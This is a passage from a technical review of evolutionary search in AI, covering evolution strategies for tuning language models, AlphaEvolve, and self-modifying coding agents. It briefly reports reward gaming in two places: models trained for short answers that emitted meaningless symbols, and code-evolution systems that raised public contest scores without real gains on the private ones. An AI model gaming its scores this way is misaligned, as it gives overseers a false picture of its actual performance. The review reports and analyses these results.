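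In the first two rows, the genotype has more numbers to find than a direct encoding, which would simply list the network's weights. The program that grew the pole-balancer succeeded completely, but the spacecraft controller averaged 116, and the task counts as solved at 200. The number of parameters in such a program doesn't rise with the size of the network, so it could in principle work better than direct encoding for larger networks, but nobody has shown this.

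Najarro and colleagues attribute the neglect of growing networks to algorithms that are either not expressive enough or not efficiently searchable. Fixing one problem tends to worsen the other. Short, simple sets of rules are quick to search but can produce only certain kinds of network. HyperNEAT has difficulty with exceptions, and the L-system can't produce most wiring patterns. Richer rules can produce more kinds of network, but there are far more sets of them to search, and most grow into useless networks.

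Growth can also magnify mutations. In the ring example, one deleted digit broke the network in two places, and in Tarapore and Mouret's experiment a typical mutation cut the CPPN-wired neural network's performance by almost four-fifths. Animal development has evolved protection against such damage over a long time, but growth rules that researchers write from scratch lack it. Growing each candidate also adds to the computation.

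Development may still be a missing ingredient. No experiment here combined networks large enough to make a direct encoding hopeless with tasks varied enough to need both repetition and exceptions. A convincing test would compare a direct encoding, a formula such as HyperNEAT's, and an encoding that grows the network, all on the same tasks at steadily increasing network sizes. Each would need its own well-tuned mutation rate, and the computation used for growth would have to be counted.

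On present evidence, though, growing networks from genomes has not produced the hoped-for benefits. Reusing parts of a genotype clearly helps when a problem is regular, but a formula can provide reuse without an embryo. The main evidence that growth itself improves the search is a single eightfold advantage on a very easy task. Researchers who wanted to evolve much larger networks have mostly used evolution strategies, which mutate the weights directly instead of growing the network.

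## Evolving the weights of a network directly

Researchers now apply evolution strategies to language models with billions of weights. This is a good test of whether artificial evolution depends on growing networks from short genotypes. If it did, a search over raw weights should fail once a network has millions of them.

### One update with two weights

A modern evolution strategy keeps one set of weights, the parent. It makes *n* copies, adds random noise to every weight in each copy, and scores them all. It then moves the parent towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, give the update as

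new *θ* = *θ* + *α*/(*nσ*) · (*F*₁*ε*₁ + *F*₂*ε*₂ + … + *F*ₙ*ε*ₙ)

Here *θ* is the parent's list of weights, *ε*ᵢ is the random noise for copy *i*, *σ* sets how strongly the noise changes the weights, *F*ᵢ is the copy's score, and *α* sets the step size.

Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1, and its score is −(*w*₁ − 3)² − (*w*₂ − 2)². It scores −5, and the best weights would be 3 and 2. The program has no access to this formula and can only measure scores. With *σ* = 0.1 and four copies, it might produce the following results.

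| Noise | Weights of the copy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.1 and 1.1 | −4.42 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.9 and 0.9 | −5.62 |
| (1, −1) | 1.1 and 0.9 | −4.82 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.9 and 1.1 | −5.22 |

For *w*₁, multiplying each score by its noise and adding the results gives −4.42 + 5.62 − 4.82 + 5.22 = 1.6. The same sum for *w*₂ is 0.8. Dividing both by *nσ*, which is 0.4, gives 4 and 2. These are exactly the slopes of the score at the starting point, which together make up its gradient. If *α* is 0.1, the weights become 1.4 and 1.2, and the score rises from −5 to −3.2.

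The estimate is exact here only because the noise is evenly spread. With just the bottom two copies in the table, the estimate would be 2 and −2, and *w*₂ would move the wrong way. The score would still rise, to −4.68, because the gain from *w*₁ outweighs the loss from *w*₂.

### Why the estimate gets noisier

The method works from scores alone because noise that pushes a weight in a helpful direction tends to come with a higher score. Over many copies, the effects of all the other weights average out. The result is the gradient of a blurred score, which is the score averaged over weights near the parent's. The blurring gives even a pass-or-fail score a slope to follow.

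But each copy yields only one number, which mixes the effects of every weight. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that, on a simple landscape with *d* weights and *N* copies, the random sideways part of an update is about √((*d* − 1)/*N*) times as large as the useful part. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, it is about 15,000 times as large. Making the two parts equal would take about as many copies as weights.

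Backpropagation doesn't have this problem, because it calculates the slope for every weight in a single pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) reports that an evolution strategy could be 1,000 times slower than backpropagation at learning to recognise handwritten digits. Evolution strategies become competitive when nobody can calculate the gradient exactly, for example when the only score is the result of a whole game.

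The number of weights in a network may exaggerate how hard it is to evolve. Salimans and colleagues point out that duplicating a network's inputs doubles its weights without making the problem any harder. The difficulty depends on how many independent directions in weight space affect the score, and they got slightly better results from larger networks.

### Atari games

Salimans and colleagues used the evolution strategy to train networks to play 51 Atari video games. They compared it with A3C, a reinforcement learning method that tries out actions and uses gradient descent to make the rewarded ones more likely. With about the same amount of computation, the evolution strategy did better on 23 games and worse on 28, though it needed several times as much game play. It was also easy to divide among machines. Each machine could reconstruct the others' noise from their random seeds, so they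 had to exchange only scores. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with about 11 hours on 18.

OpenAI warned that, despite its name, the method has very little to do with biological evolution. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) classed it as a gradient method and tested whether a true genetic algorithm could work on networks of similar size. The algorithm kept about 1,000 networks, each with more than four million weights. In every generation it chose parents from the best performers, added random noise to copies of them, and carried over the best network unchanged. It didn't use crossover.

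On 13 Atari games, the genetic algorithm, the evolution strategy and a reinforcement learning method called DQN each got the best score on three, and A3C did on the other four. So ordinary mutation and selection can search millions of separately listed weights, which many researchers had doubted. However, some of the games needed little searching. On two, the genetic algorithm passed DQN's final score within one generation, and picking the best of many random networks beat A3C on six of the 13.

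Such and colleagues also stored each network as the list of random seeds that had produced its mutations, which took up at least 8,000 times less space than the weights. This genotype is very short for a large network, but it has none of the advantages of an embryo. Each seed produces a new random change to every weight, so the genotype can't reuse a pattern or change several related parts together.

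### Tuning language models

In 2025 the method reached networks about a thousand times larger. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tuned every weight of seven language models, each with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They used 30 copies per update, while earlier work on far smaller networks had used thousands. The main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3.

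Accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points with the evolution strategy and by about 21 points with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to output meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did this in the researchers' tests.

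The advantage on Countdown has not held up well. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same evolutionary code and found that GRPO was slightly better on nearly every task. The table shows accuracy in percent for two models that both groups tested on Countdown. For Qiu and colleagues, it gives the better of two GRPO settings.

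| Model | Tested by | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

On the Llama model, the two groups report nearly the same score for the evolution strategy, but their GRPO scores differ by 23 points. Qiu and colleagues probably did not get the best results GRPO can give. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), a third comparison, found the evolution strategy ahead by 1.5 to 5.2 points on four tasks. Overall, the two approaches seem about equally accurate.

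Evolution strategies may still be the better choice for some tasks. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, tuned models with up to 32 billion weights and counted a problem as solved if any of several sampled answers was right. Reinforcement learning tended to do better when the model had one attempt, and evolution strategies did better when it had more than about two. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to predict, in a separate conversation, whether they could answer a question. Backpropagation can't trace a gradient from one conversation to the other, but an evolution strategy needs only a score for the pair of conversations.

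### Why 30 copies are enough

All these models had already learned language, arithmetic and much else by gradient descent on human text, and there is good evidence that this is why so few copies are enough. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) examined weights close to those of trained models. Weights that do better on a given task are common around large, well-trained models, but so rare around small ones that random sampling has almost no chance of finding them. Trying random changes, keeping the best copies and combining their answers by vote was competitive with GRPO and evolution strategies.

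*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models and, for 12 of them, found copies that did better on a set of school mathematics problems. But random changes never improved any model on the three behaviours that only a very narrow range of weights could produce.

Some of these gains may have little to do with the weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left a model's weights unchanged and added a random bias to the scores it uses to choose each next word. With the same selection and voting, this worked at least as well as changing the weights on most reasoning tasks. Evidently the model could already produce the right answers, and only needed some variety in its outputs and a way to choose among them.

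Larger models also do not seem to need more copies, although they should if the number of weights were what mattered. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion weights got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies and needed at least 32 to keep improving. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights did nearly as well with 16 as with 64. The type of score also affects how many copies are needed. According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a graded score can work with a single pair of copies, whereas a pass-or-fail score may need about 30.

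Pretraining, the initial training on text, can therefore substitute for growth, contrary to the bottleneck argument's assumption, because it leaves a network in a state where random changes are often useful. However, pretraining is not evolution, and tuning an ability that a network already has, or nearly has, is a much smaller achievement than producing it.

### Progress without better offspring

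Even in tuning, the process is less like natural selection than it seems. Dailey and colleagues tuned a model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. At the start, a sizeable share of the 30 copies beat the parent. Partway through, almost none did, yet the parent kept improving, although Salimans and colleagues had considered it crucial that some copies do better than the parent.

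This is because random noise vectors in a high-dimensional space all have nearly the same length, so every copy is about equally far from the parent and loses a similar amount by being moved. The remaining differences between their scores show which directions are better, and a small step along the weighted average of the noise avoids most of that loss. With smaller noise, more copies beat the parent, but training made much less progress because the differences in score were too small to be reliable. Taking a small step toward the best copy alone also worked, though not as well as averaging.

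A genetic algorithm like that of Such and colleagues would get stuck at this point, because it would have no better copy to select. The success of evolution strategies is therefore weak evidence that random mutations often improve a network, which is what a search by selection needs.

### Drift and forgetting

The tuning results show that evolution strategies can work on language models even though little of each update points in a useful direction. Most directions have almost no effect on the task, so moving along them at random does little harm to the score, though it can still harm the model's other abilities. *Hyper-ES* (2026) is therefore too pessimistic in arguing that evolution strategies must be ineffective and unstable on these models.

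Hoy and colleagues describe this movement as a random walk, which should carry the weights a distance of about *α*√(*dT*/*N*) after *T* updates. They used 30 copies (*N*), a step size (*α*) of 0.00075 and a model with about 4 billion weights (*d*), for which the formula gives 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO reached similar accuracy but moved the weights by only 1.0 and 1.8, so nearly all the movement under the evolution strategy was random drift.

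While the model learned four tasks in a row with the evolution strategy, its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent. With GRPO it rose slightly, to 78.3 percent. But the evolution strategy improved the model's ability to follow instructions, while GRPO reduced it. Abdi and colleagues found a larger loss in a smaller model. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by about 10 percent, and much of that decline came after the model had stopped improving at Countdown, so stopping early limits the damage. More copies would also reduce the drift, but each additional copy has to be run and scored.

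### Starting from random weights

Producing an ability from nothing takes far larger populations. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious attempt, which uses a kind of noise called EGGROLL that takes less computation. A network stores most of its weights in large tables, and for a table of 1,000 by 1,000, ordinary noise requires a million random numbers per copy. EGGROLL draws one list of 1,000 numbers for the rows and another for the columns, then fills each cell with the product of its row and column numbers. This "low-rank" noise needs only 2,000 random numbers, and a graphics processor can share most of its work among the copies. Each copy's noise follows a simple pattern, but the average over many copies can be as complex as any other update. On models with a billion weights, training was about a hundred times faster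 than with ordinary noise and reached up to 91 percent of the speed of running the model without training.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained a small language model from random weights to predict text one character at a time. They scored it by the number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better, and guessing at random would need 8. With 1,048,576 copies per update, the model reached 3.40 bits. A Transformer (the standard design for language models) with the same number of layers and width, trained with backpropagation, reached 3.58 bits. With two copies per update, the evolved model did far worse.

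The evolved model did better partly because the Transformer it was compared with was trained with plain gradient descent, whereas engineers normally use more sophisticated versions such as Adam. The evolved model also took about 180 times as much processor time. But it made better use of data, since both models were trained on the same amount of text per update. That could make the method worthwhile when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful.

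Later work has reduced the computation needed without removing the underlying problem. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) used a closely related method on models with about 8.4 million weights. With about 150 hours of processor time, its own version of EGGROLL reached 3.19 bits per byte on a different collection of text, and a single network trained with the paper's basic method reached between 2.89 and 3.04. Raising the number of random directions per update from 64 to 1,024 did not improve the results, because it left time for fewer updates.

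Splitting the model into two halves that learned separately from different kinds of text did help, lowering the figure to 2.54. Each half had fewer weights adding noise to its score, but the halves could no longer share what they learned. Training still relied partly on gradients, which were calculated exactly for the output layer. The largest model that Chaubard and colleagues mention as trained from scratch is GPT-2 Small, a 2019 design with about 124 million weights, which another group trained using structured noise.

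Chaubard and colleagues also explain why training large models this way takes so much computation. The number of copies has to grow in proportion to the number of weights to keep the estimate equally accurate, and the computation for each copy grows in the same proportion. A model 1,000 times as large would therefore need a million times as much computation per update, compared with 1,000 times for backpropagation. The computation would grow more slowly if learning to predict text depends on far fewer directions than a model has weights, as the remark by Salimans and colleagues about duplicate inputs suggests. None of these experiments is large enough to test this.

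## Language models as the source of mutations

Evolution strategies change a network's weights at random. The other form of evolutionary search that now runs at scale evolves programs, using a language model to write the changes. Lenat thought a search for programs needed a general source of plausible mutations, and the language model provides one.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the approach to Evolution through Large Models, in which a model trained on code mutated programs. Google DeepMind followed with FunSearch, which evolved single functions of up to 20 lines. In May 2025 it introduced AlphaEvolve, which evolves whole files of up to several hundred lines.

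### One round of AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop with the same parts as a genetic algorithm. The user supplies a starting program, with comments marking the parts that may change, and an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very crude as long as it runs.

AlphaEvolve keeps an archive of scored programs. Each round, it draws a parent from the archive, along with other programs to serve as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt with their scores. The user can add background such as equations or research papers. A language model then writes an edit, which lists passages of the parent to replace and the new text for each. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, runs the evaluator on the resulting child and adds the child to the archive, where it can become a parent.

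In one example, the program trains a network to classify images. The prompt contains an earlier version, which classified 79.6 percent of images correctly, and the current version, which classifies 86.2 percent correctly. The language model proposes a larger network with six blocks of layers instead of three. It also switches to a training method that discourages large weights, and explains why each change should help.

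Evaluating a program can take up to about 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve can test each child on easy cases first and drop it if it does badly. It used two language models, a fast one that produced many suggestions and a stronger one that produced fewer but better ones.

### Plausible edits and their cost

A random mutation would have been very unlikely to produce the edit to the image classifier. Each new block needs a well-formed line of code and a suitable width, and one mistake could stop the whole program. A language model has learned from human code which pieces belong together, so it can change several of them at once, just as development can change several parts of an animal together.

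In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues measured how reliable such edits are. For each of 36 moments when a search had found a new best program, they gave a model the same prompt ten more times. In the median case, all ten new programs ran and the evaluator accepted them. The new programs were hardly ever identical to the original, but in the median case they earned 76 percent of its score. By contrast, most of the random edits that Schulte and colleagues made to working programs caused a test to fail, though the comparison is rough because the model's prompts had already led to a success once.

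The search can be much shorter when fewer candidates are broken. FunSearch needed millions of samples from small models, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands from large ones. AutoML-Zero, which mutated code at random, may have tested trillions of algorithms, though on a different problem.

Improvements are still rare. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, on making a low-level program (a kernel) run in fewer processor cycles. Only 12 of OpenEvolve's 363 candidates beat the previous best.

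The patterns a model has learned from code can also limit the search. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection and had a model mutate a program 300 times in a row, accepting every valid result. The programs steered an agent around a grid, using a tiny language with actions such as turning left and tests such as whether there is a wall ahead. To separate deep changes from superficial ones, the researchers compared only the programs' structure, ignoring specific actions and directions.

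In 87 percent of the 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures. Replacing random branches of the program, as classical genetic programming does, produced about 143. Many of the model's chains settled into short cycles, sometimes alternating between two programs.

The wording of the prompt had a large and unpredictable effect. Chains averaged 140 structures when the model was told to make "exploratory modifications", but only 1.7 when it was told to make a small mutation. Results also varied by model. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on reached as many as 225 structures, while Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one. Convergence is therefore avoidable. Selection may also help a search escape it, but the experiment had no selection and so could not test this. Still, engineers cannot assume that a model will supply variety, as they can with random mutation.

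### What AlphaEvolve has found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices. Multiplying two 4-by-4 tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications with the schoolbook method and 49 with Volker Strassen's 1969 method. AlphaEvolve evolved a search algorithm, which then found a procedure that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. Each problem was to construct an object, such as an arrangement of spheres, whose quality a program can check.

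A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed practical uses of the system. It improved a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, which reduced mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent. With its help, a neural network could find workable solutions to over 88 percent of power-grid problems, up from 14 percent. It reduced the data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each request by 20 percent. It also helped mathematicians solve several problems posed by Paul Erdős. On 9 July 2026, Beyer's *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (2026) announced its general release to Google Cloud customers.

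These results clearly show that the method is useful, but not how much evolution contributes, because the list includes no comparison with simpler ways of using the same models.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program the user gives it. A more ambitious idea is to have such a system improve its own code. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that changes its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

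The system evolves a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. The model's weights never change. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent examines records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

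After 80 rounds, the best agent could view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file. It also made several attempts at each task and used a model to choose among them. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot.

| Evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
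| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with the model o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

Scores on the benchmark used for selection may overstate the agents' ability, since the search kept whatever did well on it. But the agents also improved on the other benchmark and with other models, so many of the changes must be useful in general.

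Two further experiments tested which parts of the method mattered. In one, the first agent made all the changes, so later improvements could not help produce better changes, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made further progress harder. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored worse than their parents, much like the harmful mutations on the way to EQU in Avida.

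Several successors change how the search works. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its descendants' success as well as its own. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents as also letting the system edit the procedure that modifies the agents.

The largest reported gain comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, their evolved agent solved 93.3 percent of Polyglot, up from 50.8 percent at the start. The same agent code solved 96.9 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead.

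Liu and colleagues achieved this by giving the model more evidence before each edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine bases an edit on one failed task. Suppose that task depends on six parts of the agent, one of which is faulty. The failure alone does not show which one. If a second task fails for the same reason but shares only two of those parts, the fault must be in one of those two. The researchers prove that such comparisons speed up the search in a simplified model where each part of an agent is either right or wrong.

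Another kind of edit brings back crossover. The model compares an agent that failed a task with an agent from a different lineage that attempted the same task. It identifies what the second agent did differently and writes something similar for the first. This avoids the main weakness of ordinary crossover, because the model adapts the idea to the first agent's code instead of copying code from the second.

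### Inside the runs

A rising score could come from new algorithms or from much more modest changes. Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 runs, each lasting 100 rounds, of four evolutionary systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. They used a model to sort every edit into one or more of nine categories and checked a sample of its labels by hand.

The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical constants. Edits that changed the program's overall design, made it more efficient or brought in an outside software library were less common but more likely to raise the score. In the median run, about 30 percent of the lines that edits added were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had already deleted, usually only a few rounds earlier. This repetition occurred with every system and model, and it became more frequent over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

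The line of descent from the starting program to the best one was short, with a median of six steps in mathematics and four in competitive programming, so most programs in a run contributed nothing to the final result. These runs mostly made a few good changes to a program that already worked. Natural selection also discards most variants, but it has built complex organisms through very long lines of descent.

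On the mathematical tasks, much of the later progress came from fine-tuning constants. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and adjusted their constants with an ordinary optimisation method, using only 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program that evolution had found by the end of the run. In one case it scored 0.886, while the full run reached only 0.521.

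### Evolution against plain sampling

If only a few steps separate the starting program from the best one, a good model might find an equally good program without evolution. Gideoni, Risi and Gal tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) with two simple methods. Independent sampling asks the model for many separate solutions and keeps the best. Sequential sampling asks for a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran, regardless of their scores, and asks for another batch.

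They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, and with AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions. The table shows the number of problems on which each simple method did at least as well.

| Tasks | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
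| Ten optimisation contests | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 2 | 6 |

Every method used similar models and had a budget of 20 dollars for each mathematical problem. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each, so some of the results may be due to luck. AlphaEvolve had done better than sequential sampling on five of the nine problems, probably with a much larger budget. The biggest gap was on the kissing number problem, where the goal is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 spheres, while both simple methods reached 438.

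Independent sampling should be enough when a model has a reasonable chance of writing a good solution outright. If that chance is one in 50, 200 attempts have a 98 percent probability of including at least one good solution. If the solution takes three successive improvements, each with the same odds, sampling needs about 125,000 attempts on average, while a search that keeps each improvement needs about 150. Better models can make larger improvements in one step, which reduces the number of problems that need evolution but makes harder problems worth attempting.

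*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports a similar result on the task of finding short DNA patterns to which proteins bind. Smith had built an agent that formed hypotheses, predicted results and learned from its errors, and the agent produced an algorithm that beat a standard tool. Smith then tested which parts of this procedure mattered, following a plan fixed in advance. Seven of ten versions did no better than taking repeated samples from the same model and keeping the best. The full procedure did worse than repeated sampling and used seven to eight times as much text. The best version showed the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt.

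Smith concludes that sampling, selection and remixing are what works, and that AlphaEvolve was right to rely on them. The experiment supports sampling and selection better than remixing, because its simplest loops had no population to remix. It also covers only one main task.

### When a population helped

Other experiments have found that searching as a population helps. Qu and colleagues had four agents work on the same problem and share their programs and notes. On all three tasks in this comparison, the four did better than the best of four agents working separately, so the benefit did not come only from extra computation.

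On the kernel task, the best previous solution took 1,363 processor cycles. A single agent got this down to 1,350, and four agents working together got it down to 1,103. About a third of the four agents' attempts started from another agent's program. These attempts set a new record 17 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for all attempts, and produced two-thirds of the records.

However, CORAL is unlike a genetic algorithm because its agents decide which earlier programs to study, when to test a draft and what to write down. In another comparison, even a single agent equalled or beat three systems with more rigid evolutionary rules on all 11 tasks. Population search helped most when the members could also judge what was worth borrowing.

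*ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied selection to ideas as well as programs. The system uses a model to find features that separate good programs from bad ones, such as a final step that refines the solution. It then requests new programs that add or remove one of these features, and repeats the requests that work best. Each method tested 200 programs on each of 11 mathematical tasks. ExpEvolve's average result was better than sequential sampling's on ten tasks and equal on one in runs of 20 rounds, and better on eight and equal on three in runs of ten. It also beat ShinkaEvolve on all 11 tasks.

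Chen and colleagues repeated each run only three times, and their system still uses about half its attempts for sequential sampling. But they used sampling as the baseline, as Gideoni and colleagues had recommended, and found a consistent advantage over it. Selection can therefore improve a good model's results, although an elaborate evolutionary system does not guarantee an improvement.

### Borrowed intelligence

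AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes, the role Turing imagined for an intelligent experimenter. The model learned to program by gradient descent on human writing, so AlphaEvolve's success is not evidence that blind mutation and selection could produce intelligence. The search starts with a broadly capable system and applies it to a narrower problem.

People still supply the fitness function. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, because AlphaEvolve can't score the results. People also decide what the search is allowed to vary. In a mathematical example from Gideoni and colleagues, the goal was to lower a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all stopped at 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement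 about 20 times as large as the first.

Language models don't protect against a misleading test either. Some of the contest problems that Pelleriti and colleagues used have a public score, which guides the search, and a private one, which decides the contest. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems for which the researchers checked both scores, improving the public score without a matching gain in the private one. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points.

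General intelligence still has no evaluator. A language model could act as the judge, as in OMNI-EPIC, but the search would then reward anything the model wrongly rates as intelligent.

### Loops that improve their own models

These systems have begun to improve the technology they run on. AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Gemini, the model that writes its edits, by about 1 percent, according to Novikov and colleagues. Halving the training time would take 69 successive reductions of that size. AlphaEvolve also proposed a circuit design that Google built into its next generation of AI chips. Google DeepMind says the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, although that model does not run AlphaEvolve.

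The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score by changing only the code around a fixed model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its training script and produce a new model. They did not try this because of the computation it would require. Even without training, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Sakana AI, which took part in that project, expects such loops to become much more important. In June 2026 it opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI. WinBuzzer's *Sakana AI Opens Lab For Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the company hopes to reduce the field's dependence on chips and expensive training runs. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* argues that human intelligence came from open-ended evolution under strict constraints, so AI could also advance by building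 on its own discoveries instead of by brute-force scaling.

The analogy with evolution is weak when it comes to computation, because repeating human evolution would take far more of it than training a language model does. Self-improving systems may save computation because a language model proposes better changes than random mutation does. This is a reason to expect them to do better than natural evolution, but it depends on the model's training, which itself takes a lot of computation.

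Sakana AI (2026) makes a stronger argument in its September announcement of a group for speculative research. It points out that brains learn continuously and need far less data than current models, so better designs probably exist. The first versions of such a design might perform worse than today's models, as neural networks did for decades before they outperformed other methods. A loop that keeps only the highest scorers would discard these early versions. An archive like that of the Darwin Gödel Machine could keep them, but it has so far preserved only variations on a coding agent. Nobody has shown that it could keep a new kind of model through a long period of poor results.
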